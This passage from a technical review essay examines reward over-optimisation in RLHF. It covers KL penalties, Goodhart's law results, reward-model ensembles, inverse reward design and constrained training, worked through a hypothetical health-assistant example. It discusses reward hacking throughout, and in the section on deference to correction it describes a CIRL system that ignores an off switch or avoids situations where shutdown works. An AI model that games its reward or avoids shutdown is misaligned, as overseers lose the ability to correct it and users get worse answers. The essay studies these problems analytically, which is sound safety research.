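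Some researchers doubt that distance from the reference policy is the right thing to control. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that KL control still maximises the same flawed proxy within a smaller region, and argues for correcting the reward instead. It also cites two projects from 2025 that trained models to reason without a KL penalty, one of them using rule-based rewards. That is consistent with the argument for staying close to the reference policy, because a rule that checks the answer to a mathematical problem may remain accurate far from that policy, whereas a model of people's preferences may not.

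Early stopping is also difficult because, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues, nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues did predict where the gold score would peak for different reward model sizes, but they had a gold model to fit the constants. A developer who could measure the true objective that easily would have less need for a proxy.

### The angle between two rewards

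In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its corresponding reward. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces.

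At first, training on the proxy moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it must turn and move along it in a direction that still raises the proxy. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward falls. The policy turns again at each further face, and any of these turns could also make the true reward fall.

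They measured how often such falls occur in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. The true reward rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

Their early-stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A step at an angle φ to the proxy can't lower any reward within θ of the proxy as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. The proxy's gain per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, so training is safe while this gain is at least sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30°, the developer stops once the gain per unit of movement falls to half its maximum.

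The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops as soon as further optimisation would lower any candidate reward within the bound, even though the true reward would often have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expensive checks such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too small, the guarantee fails, and the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

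### Correlation under a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a quantity that is easier to interpret, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They call a proxy r-correlated if this correlation is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy plays the same role as a reference policy. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

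One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars try to reduce everyone's commuting time. Average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But a system that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the motorway move quickly while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the data behind the original correlation included hardly any such cases.

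Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let ΔT and ΔP be the improvements in true and proxy reward over the base policy, each divided by its standard deviation under that policy. Then

ΔT ≥ (1/r) × (ΔP − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy. It averages how many times more often the new policy visits each combination of state and action than the base policy does, minus 1. If the proxy improvement exceeds the square-root term, the true reward must have improved too. That term is 0.6√χ² when the correlation is 0.8 and 0.14√χ² when it is 0.99, so a more reliable proxy allows the policy to move further from the base policy.

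The theorem supports the usual practice of keeping the new policy close to the base policy, but with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures instead of the KL divergence between their actions. A KL penalty on actions compares the two policies' choices in each state, and small differences can add up over many steps. In a simulation of blood glucose control, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures also accounts for the states the policy reaches. Chi-squared divergence rises much faster than KL divergence when the new policy does things the base policy almost never did.

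The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength tried for each method. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
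| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, optimisation did worse than the base policy in every environment. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage but produced almost no improvement in the pandemic simulation and none in glucose control. The occupancy penalty beat the base policy in every environment. For a language model giving a single reply, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so the small gain in the language-model row comes from replacing KL with chi-squared divergence. The way policies are compared should matter more for agents that take many steps. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of all the penalties, since a developer who can't observe the true reward would have to choose the penalty strength some other way.

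### When small distances allow large errors

A small KL divergence limits the damage only if extreme errors in the reward are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper proves that if U has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the heavy tail comes from the error and V has a light tail, the true value of such a policy stays close to the reference policy's.

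Suppose, for instance, that under the old policy the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t². A reward above a million then occurs once in a trillion answers. A new policy that produces such answers once in every 10,000 raises the average reward by more than 100, yet its KL divergence from the old policy is only about 0.002 nats. The two policies behave almost identically nearly all the time, and the rare exceptions add little to the penalty.

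With light tails this can't happen, because a small KL divergence allows only a small change in average reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring text in 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so the search gave no sign of the catastrophic case. They infer that the errors in these models probably had light tails too. They add that training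 need not end in the catastrophic policy even with heavy tails, and that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. They also conclude that KL regularisation alone cannot explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that, for a given correlation between the proxy and the goal, the amount of selection that is safe depends heavily on the tail of the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a developer who keeps only the top fraction of options by proxy score. If the errors have a thick tail, keeping a smaller fraction than about √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation. The limit is roughly the top 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, the developer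 can select far more narrowly. At a correlation of 0.99, the proxy then remains informative until the selected fraction falls to a few in a hundred billion.

The effect of selecting for a proxy depends on how the error relates to the goal, as well as on the error's tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error and the goal are independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for the proxy still raises the goal without limit, whatever the dependence. The paper also constructs a case in which the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. Selecting for the proxy then drives the goal towards its minimum. The goal falls faster in this case when the error's tail is lighter, so a developer who checked only how heavy the tail was could misjudge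 the danger.

### One measurement for several contexts

Someone has to measure the correlation, the angle or the tail in some mix of contexts, and none of these results guarantees that the measurement will hold in another mix.

In the health example, suppose the reference policy gives the short answer (S) 30% of the time, full dosing instructions (F) 60% of the time and "seek care now" (R) 10% of the time in every context. This policy's average value is 8.2 in routine cases and 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × (−20) + 0.1 × 10 = −10.4 in emergencies. The developer optimises the pooled score with a KL penalty of strength β. The pooled score is 5.6 for S, 7 for F and 4.6 for R. The formula for π* gives the following results.

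| Penalty strength β | Share of F | Value in routine cases | Value in emergencies | Average in training (10% emergencies) | Average on the night line (50% emergencies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 8.2 | −10.4 | 6.3 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 64% | 8.4 | −11.4 | 6.4 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 77% | 9.0 | −14.6 | 6.6 | −2.8 |
| 1 | 88% | 9.5 | −17.2 | 6.8 | −3.9 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 10 | −20 | 7 | −5 |

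With any finite penalty, the assistant serves emergency callers worse than the reference policy does. The pooled score ranks the answers in the reverse of their order in an emergency, so any shift towards a higher pooled score makes the replies to these callers worse. Every reduction of the penalty still looks like an improvement in training, and it is a real improvement for the training mix.

A tight limit on distance from the reference policy would not reveal the problem. F was already that policy's most common answer, with probability 0.6, so a policy that always answers F is only log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, away. Gao and colleagues studied best-of-n sampling at up to 20 times that distance.

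The quantities in the guarantees change with the callers. In the training mix, the pooled score has a correlation of 0.12 with the true value under the reference policy, so it is a correlated proxy as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. On the night line the correlation is −0.38, and their theorem no longer applies. The angle between the pooled score and the average true value is 0° in training and 169° on the night line, so a stopping rule with θ set from the training data would fail from the first step. Only the callers differ between the two calculations, so a penalty for departing from the reference policy can't reflect the change.

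A test for heavy tails would not reveal a problem either, since every value in the example lies between −20 and 10. But the error depends on the true value. The pooled score for F is 3 points too low in routine cases and 27 points too high in emergencies, so the largest overestimate comes where the answer is worst. A hidden context can easily create this kind of dependence.

Regularisation does better if the reference policy already responds to the context. Suppose callers' wording usually reveals an emergency, and the reference policy then gives R 90% of the time and S and F 5% each, which is worth 8.1. Optimising the same pooled score with β = 10 lowers this only to 7.7, while β = 1 lowers it to −1.1. A strong penalty can therefore preserve useful sensitivity to context that the reward model lacks. This is probably the best argument for regularisation when objectives vary, but it depends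 on how well the reference policy handles each context.

A developer might also vary the penalty by context. If the system can recognise emergencies, penalising departures from the reference policy more heavily there reduces the damage. But with the original reference policy, even an infinitely strong penalty leaves the value in emergencies at −10.4, when R would be worth 10. To reach R, the assistant has to move 2.3 nats from the reference policy, over four times as far as the harmful move to F, so a limit strict enough to block the move to F would also block the move to R. If the reward uses the emergency values instead of the pooled ones, the assistant gives R 99.9% of the time with a penalty of β = 1.

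The budget of Aouad and colleagues is an average over prompts, so the policy can move further on some prompts than on others. Optimisation will move it furthest where the proxy can increase most, whether or not the proxy is accurate there. Their model assumes the same p for every prompt. If p could vary, their rule would give a smaller budget to contexts with less relevant data. The difference would be modest because the budget grows with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so a context with nine times as many would get about 2.2 nats more. In the health example, this rule would let the policy move least in emergencies, which are rare in the data, even though that is where it needs to move most.

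### Baker's model of incentives

Economists have a simple model of the loss from using one strength of optimisation in every context. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) analyses contracts that pay a worker according to something other than the employer's real objective. In a simplified version, the worker observes the circumstances and chooses an effort e, which costs e²/2. Each unit of effort is worth V to the employer and raises the performance measure by P. Both V and P depend on the circumstances.

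The contract pays b for each unit of the performance measure, so the worker receives bPe and chooses e = bP. The incentive strength b plays a part similar to 1/β in the KL objective, since a larger b means harder optimisation of the proxy. Substituting the worker's choice into the value of the effort minus its cost, and averaging over circumstances, gives an expected gain of

b E[VP] − b² E[P²]/2.

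This is largest at b = E[VP]/E[P²], where it equals (E[VP])²/(2E[P²]). If the worker instead responded directly to the real objective, the effort would be V and the expected gain E[V²]/2. The best single incentive strength therefore secures a share

(E[VP])² / (E[V²] E[P²])

of the attainable gain. The share is the squared cosine of the angle between V and P, treated as lists of values weighted by how often each context occurs. It equals 1 only if V and P stay in the same proportion in every context.

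For example, effort might be worth V = 1 in the first of two equally likely contexts and V = 0 in the second, but raise the measure by P = 1 in both. Then E[VP] is 1/2, E[P²] is 1 and E[V²] is 1/2. The best single setting is b = 1/2, which achieves half of the attainable gain because the worker makes too little effort in the first context and wastes effort in the second. Separate contracts, with b = 1 in the first context and b = 0 in the second, achieve the whole gain.

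*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) later characterised performance measures by two separate parameters, distortion and risk. The two-context calculation includes no noise, so the loss is pure distortion, and measuring P more precisely would not reduce it.

If effort in the unfavourable context were harmful, with V = −1 instead of 0, E[VP] would be zero, and the best single setting would be not to optimise the proxy at all. A separate setting for each context would recover half of the attainable gain if b could not go below zero. To recover the rest, the contract would have to pay the worker for lowering the measure in the harmful context. Emergencies in the health example are similar, because the pooled score ranks the answers backwards and weakening the incentive does not correct the ranking.

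## Treating the reward as uncertain

Baker's contract and the KL penalty both adjust how hard a system pursues one score. A system that is uncertain about its reward instead treats that score as evidence about what people want, and several objectives may fit the evidence. The system can act freely on familiar tasks, where these objectives should agree, but holds back on unfamiliar ones, where they should diverge, even if nobody foresaw the danger. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, on familiar and unfamiliar tasks alike.

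### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest version of this argument. In its example, an engineer expects a robot to cross grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favours reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The reward omits lava because she never thought of it, and a robot that optimises the reward as written may drive through lava if that is the shortest route. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in every environment she had in mind, so her choice of reward is no evidence that she doesn't mind the robot entering lava.

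The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells crossed. If w* stands for the weights the designer really wants and w̃ for the weights she wrote down, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ lists the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The constant β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over what she wants:

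P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Calculating it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, for example with a random sample of rewards.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava total is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z, and the weight on lava drops out of the calculation. If the prior allowed any value from −10 to 10, the posterior allows the same range, however carefully the engineer chose her other weights.

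Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Maximising expected reward over many candidate reward functions is the same as maximising their average, so if the possible lava weights average zero, the robot still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample candidates from the posterior and choose the route whose worst score across the sample is highest.

They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest tests, the robot had a feature for each terrain, and the cautious robot avoided the lava while the literal one often entered it. In another test, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but in the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognized. A harder test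 replaced the terrain labels with 50 raw measurements per cell. The method still worked when the designer fitted her reward directly to those measurements, but it did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. They add that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a good approximation of the true reward. The grid worlds were also very small. According to a comment on Stuart Armstrong's research proposal *Immobile AI makes a move*, researchers on at least one later project tried to scale the method up and found it hard to get working.

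### Ensembles of reward models

With language models, developers usually get their candidate objectives from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same job. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the members' scores. Mean optimisation takes the average, worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the average. Suppose four members give an answer 2 and one mistakenly gives it 12. The average is 4, twice what it would be without the mistake. The worst-case score is 2. The variance is 16, so with λ at 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is −4, which is even lower than the worst-case score.

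Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, with or without flipped labels, while the mean rule over-optimised when labels were flipped. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

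Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real annotators. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from 16 candidate answers more than half the time.

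This diversity made the ensembles more useful. On a summarisation task, the best-of-n answers chosen by the largest single reward models beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. Ensembles that shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and ensembles with separate pretraining reached 90%. The models also needed a small correction before their scores could be combined. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the preferences a Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the constant can differ between ensemble members, and the lowest score may then reflect only that difference. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term that keeps the scores for each pair centred near zero.

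Even the most diverse ensembles rewarded some bad habits. Assistants trained against them wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became short and lost their numbers. All the members favoured these features, so cautious rules that rely on disagreement could not help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can make the same extrapolation error.

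Later work has mostly supported the less favourable view. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged verdicts from four language models from different developers. Training became smoother, but the model still found templates of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving's earlier finding that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and warns that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more conservative training on fixed data can make a model exploit its reward more when training continues online.

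Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three combination rules are closely related. If p is a distribution over the possible rewards r of an answer, the cautious score is

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

where β comes from the KL-regularised objective. As β grows, the score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the worst case. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule. The formula works for any distribution p, so its usefulness depends on what the developer is uncertain about.

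### What one environment leaves open

The engineer's reward didn't specify how good or bad lava was because lava never appeared in training. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a much smaller change of environment can cause the same trouble, even with unlimited data. A reward is partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one. This does no harm as long as the same behaviour is optimal under every candidate. But a change of environment can make different behaviour optimal under different candidates.

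The health example can illustrate this if the reward depends on what happens after the assistant replies. Suppose a caller who receives full dosing instructions (F) either treats the problem safely at home or delays urgent care. In training, 90% of these callers treat the problem safely and 10% delay urgent care. On the night line, the split is even. The table lists three candidate rewards for these outcomes.

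| Candidate | Safe home treatment | Delayed care | Average value of F in training | Average value of F on the night line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | 7 | −5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 70 | 7 | 35 |

An observer who learns only that F is worth 7 on average in training can't tell these candidates apart. Candidate A is correct, but candidate C would make F look extremely valuable on the night line because C gives delayed care a very high reward.

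Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for two environments in which some actions have different probabilities of leading to each outcome. For any original reward, and any average values chosen for those actions in the second environment, another reward gives those values there and gives every action the same average as the original in the first environment. The result requires the reward to depend on the outcome as well as the action. It covers any data that depend only on the average long-run value of each action, including expert demonstrations. Comparisons of short pieces of behaviour can provide more information. In theory, they are enough to determine the reward of every outcome that is possible in training if people's mistakes follow a particular pattern, but they provide no information about outcomes that are impossible there.

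Observing a second environment narrows the set of possible rewards. Let x be the reward for safe home treatment and y the reward for delayed care. The training data require 0.9x + 0.1y = 7. If the night line shows that F is worth −5 there, then 0.5x + 0.5y = −5, and the only solution is x = 10 and y = −20. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always leaves less ambiguity than either alone, unless one source already contains all the information in the other. They note that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar gaps, so collecting data from several environments looks more promising.

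This works because all three candidates have separate entries for the two outcomes. A candidate with a single value for F can't match both 7 and −5. With equal amounts of data from the two lines, its best fit is 1, which is wrong on both.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Bayesian learning does not by itself detect when every candidate is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to each new observation. The ratio between two candidates' weights therefore changes exponentially as data accumulate, at a rate set by the difference in how well they predict. Almost all the weight ends up on the best predictor in the set, even if its predictions are poor.

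In the original health example, suppose annotators rate F directly, giving it 10 in routine cases and −20 in emergencies, and one case in ten is an emergency. The ratings average 7, with a standard deviation of 9. If every candidate gives F one fixed value, with ratings scattered around it in a bell curve, the system treats the −20s as noise. With a flat prior, its estimate after n ratings centres on about 7 with a standard deviation of 9/√n, which is about 2 after 20 ratings and 0.09 after 10,000. By then the system assigns almost no probability to F being worse than the short answer (S), which is worth 5.6.

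An ensemble does no better. Five members trained on separate samples of 10,000 ratings would typically differ by about 0.1, so even the lowest estimate for F would be about 6.9, and worst-case optimisation would choose F. Members trained on comparisons instead of ratings would converge on the Borda ranking, which also puts F first. A system that consults people only when its candidates disagree would not consult them here, because the candidates would agree. Collecting more data would make all these systems more confident without improving the outcome for emergency callers who receive F.

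Inverse reward design has the same weakness if emergencies look like routine cases. If the developer had tested only routine questions, a caller's mention of chest pain would be a feature absent from training, and the method would rightly become cautious. In the example, though, training included emergencies, and nothing in the input distinguished them from routine cases. The method detects unfamiliar features, so it can't detect when a familiar question needs a different answer.

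*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models as compressing objectives that depend on context into a single number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. Ensemble members that leave out the same information all compress the objective in the same way. The long summaries and needless lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found are only indirect evidence for this, since they are probably failures to measure a fixed goal. But they do confirm that models trained on the same data can all make the same error.

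These ensembles discard the information in annotators' disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty, puts distributional preference learning in a separate group of methods that keep this information. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever the models disagree or the annotators' estimates vary widely. In the health example, only the annotators' estimates would reveal the uncertainty, because the ratings of F are split between 10 and −20.

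### Uncertainty about the context

Caution works much better when the candidate objectives differ by context. Suppose the assistant has one candidate objective for routine cases and another for emergencies, and doesn't know which applies. The worst score is −20 for F, 2 for S and 4 for "seek care now" (R), so the worst-case rule chooses R. R scores 7 on the night line, compared with −5 for F. The rule also doesn't require a forecast of how common emergencies will be.

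But R earns only 4.6 in the training mix, where F earns 7 and an objective that includes the context earns 10. The worst-case rule would still select R if only one caller in a million had an emergency, and nearly everyone would then get an answer worth 4 when 10 was available. Randomising helps a little, since giving S 60% of the time and R 40% of the time guarantees an average of 5.2 in either context, the best guarantee available to an assistant that can't tell the contexts apart.

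The formula of Hahami and colleagues leads to less extreme choices because it accounts for how likely each context is. The table applies it to the training mix, where p is the distribution over the two contexts.

| β | F | S | R | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the mean) | 7 | 5.6 | 4.6 | F |
| 10 | −0.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | S |
| 0.5 | −18.8 | 3.1 | 4.1 | R |
| Close to 0 (the worst case) | −20 | 2 | 4 | R |

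Moderate caution selects S, which scores 1.4 points lower than F in the training mix but is never disastrous. The uncertainty-weighted rule is less reliable here. At β = 10 it scores F at about 3 instead of −0.7, because the variance alone doesn't show that the spread comes from a rare and very bad outcome. All of these figures require each answer's actual value in each context, which comparisons don't provide.

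The answer chosen by the worst-case rule also depends on which point counts as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that rewards are relative, so a cautious planner needs a reference point. If the assistant scores each answer by how much better or worse it is than S in the same context, S always scores 0. F scores 4 in routine cases and −22 in emergencies, and R scores −2 and 8. S now replaces R as the answer with the highest worst-case score, although nobody's preferences have changed. The rule picks the reference answer unless another answer is better in every context. Hadfield-Menell's team got their best results by using the average behaviour in training as the reference point, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

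This kind of caution doesn't require a single true objective, since people might reasonably avoid answers that are terrible by any plausible standard. But it can't make up for the missing context, which accounts for the whole gap between 5.2 and 10.

### Deference to correction

Reward uncertainty also seems to make a system willing to accept correction. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the system is uncertain about its reward and learns it by interacting with a person. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that such a system treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off has the higher reward, so it has its own reason to comply.

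This reasoning depends on the system having the right set of candidates. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a small game in which a programming error removes the system's reason to comply. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the system has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. If θ is 1, the true result is −50. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in the rest of the game. Adding an off switch doesn't help because the faulty system ignores it.

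Forcing the system to obey the switch restores a positive average of 0.9. But a system that can avoid situations where the switch works will do so if it expects to gain by it. Carey considers rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed system switch itself off. A reward that exactly replaces what the system would have earned works only if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off. If avoiding the switch leaves it even slightly better off, the system will avoid it.

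A set of candidates that ignores context is also misspecified. After 10,000 ratings, the assistant in the health example is almost certain that F is the best answer. If it assumes, like Carey's system, that people choose correctly at least 99% of the time, it will conclude that a supervisor who orders it to give R to a particular caller has made a mistake. Dozens of such orders in a row might change its estimate, but in practice the supervisor would approve F for every routine caller in between.

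Policy mixing, an earlier proposal by Milli and colleagues, is meant to detect such errors. The system follows orders for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to people from then on. Carey replies that some errors would pass the check. A system that mistakes two different actions for one could predict every order perfectly and then carry out the worse action. Errors caused by missing context can also pass. The assistant would predict F every time and be right nine times out of ten, so a lenient check would approve it.

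Others have taken Carey's result to mean that the method works only under certain conditions, not that it fails. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that developers must specify the uncertainty appropriately. It adds that too much uncertainty makes a system perform badly, and suggests testing other ways to keep systems open to correction. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system will respect shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the system knows what the person has observed. The proof therefore doesn't cover a supervisor who can hear that a caller is short of breath while the assistant reads only a transcript, which is the kind of case where correction matters most. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system.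 This module would work whatever the supervisor's reason for stopping the system, provided the system has no incentive to get around it.

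## Constraining the proxy

Carey's override module only has to stop the system at the right times, which it can do without a model of what people want. Proxy constraints rely on the same idea, since they set a limit and leave the optimiser's behaviour within it unrestricted.

Developers can enforce a limit as long as their measure separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Maximising a score safely is harder, because the score must rank the highest-scoring answers correctly, including answers unlike any the developers have checked. Similarly, a smoke alarm is useful even if it goes off in the same way for small and large fires. Limits could be an advantage when objectives vary, because people who disagree about the best answer often agree about which answers nobody should give.

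### The constrained objective

If R is the reward and C is a measured cost, such as harm, the usual problem is to maximise E[R] while keeping E[C] at or below a limit d. Developers normally keep the KL penalty as well. They turn the limit into a price by optimising

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, can't be negative. Training raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

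In the health example, let the cost be 1 when an emergency caller receives full dosing instructions (F), and 0 otherwise. F then has an average cost of 0.1 in training. If the average cost is limited to 0.05, λ settles at 14, where F's penalised score is 7 − 14 × 0.1 = 5.6, the same as the score of the short answer (S). The assistant can then meet the limit exactly by giving F to half the callers and S to the rest.

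### Stopping each reward where it stops helping

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to counter over-optimisation directly. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, and rewarded it separately for matching the wording and the intent of a reference reply. An average of other measures of text quality and variety stood in for the true objective.

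They first maximised each reward alone and recorded its "proxy point", the level beyond which the evaluation score fell. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores across both rewards. Its peak was not at the two separate proxy points because the rewards were correlated, so even in this simple setting the right threshold for one reward depended on the other.

The best methods kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. They beat ordinary training with fixed weights, and the leading method also held up better when training lasted three times as long. A version that maximised the rewards but kept each below its proxy point did less well, apparently because its training was unstable. The experiment therefore supports aiming for the proxy point more than capping rewards below it.

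Thresholds 10% too low made the score level off early, and thresholds 10% too high allowed over-optimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues also found a way to search for thresholds within a single training run. They tested only one dataset, and all their methods need some access to the true objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the approach to a single learned reward model as a baseline, but this baseline still needed a gold model to locate the proxy point.

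### Limiting average harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the constraint to harm. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They also trained the cost model on labels of "safe" and "harmful", so that a cost above zero marks a response as harmful. They wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

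After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful responses in the evaluation fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the answers as more helpful. The adjustable multiplier did better than all seven fixed weightings of reward against cost. Annotators also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference.

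The cost model classified responses as safe or harmful with 95.62% accuracy in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two, after researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The new prompts may simply have been harder to classify, but a developer who relied on the first figure would still have overestimated how well the limit worked on them.

Most later work has kept the average limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason as Dai and colleagues, that a limit on every possible response is hard to solve for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the average limit holds, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets separate limits on several risks, so a low score on one can't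 offset a high score on another. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off during generation. That might make it easier to set different limits for different deployments, though someone would still have to choose them.

### Thresholds and averages when the context changes

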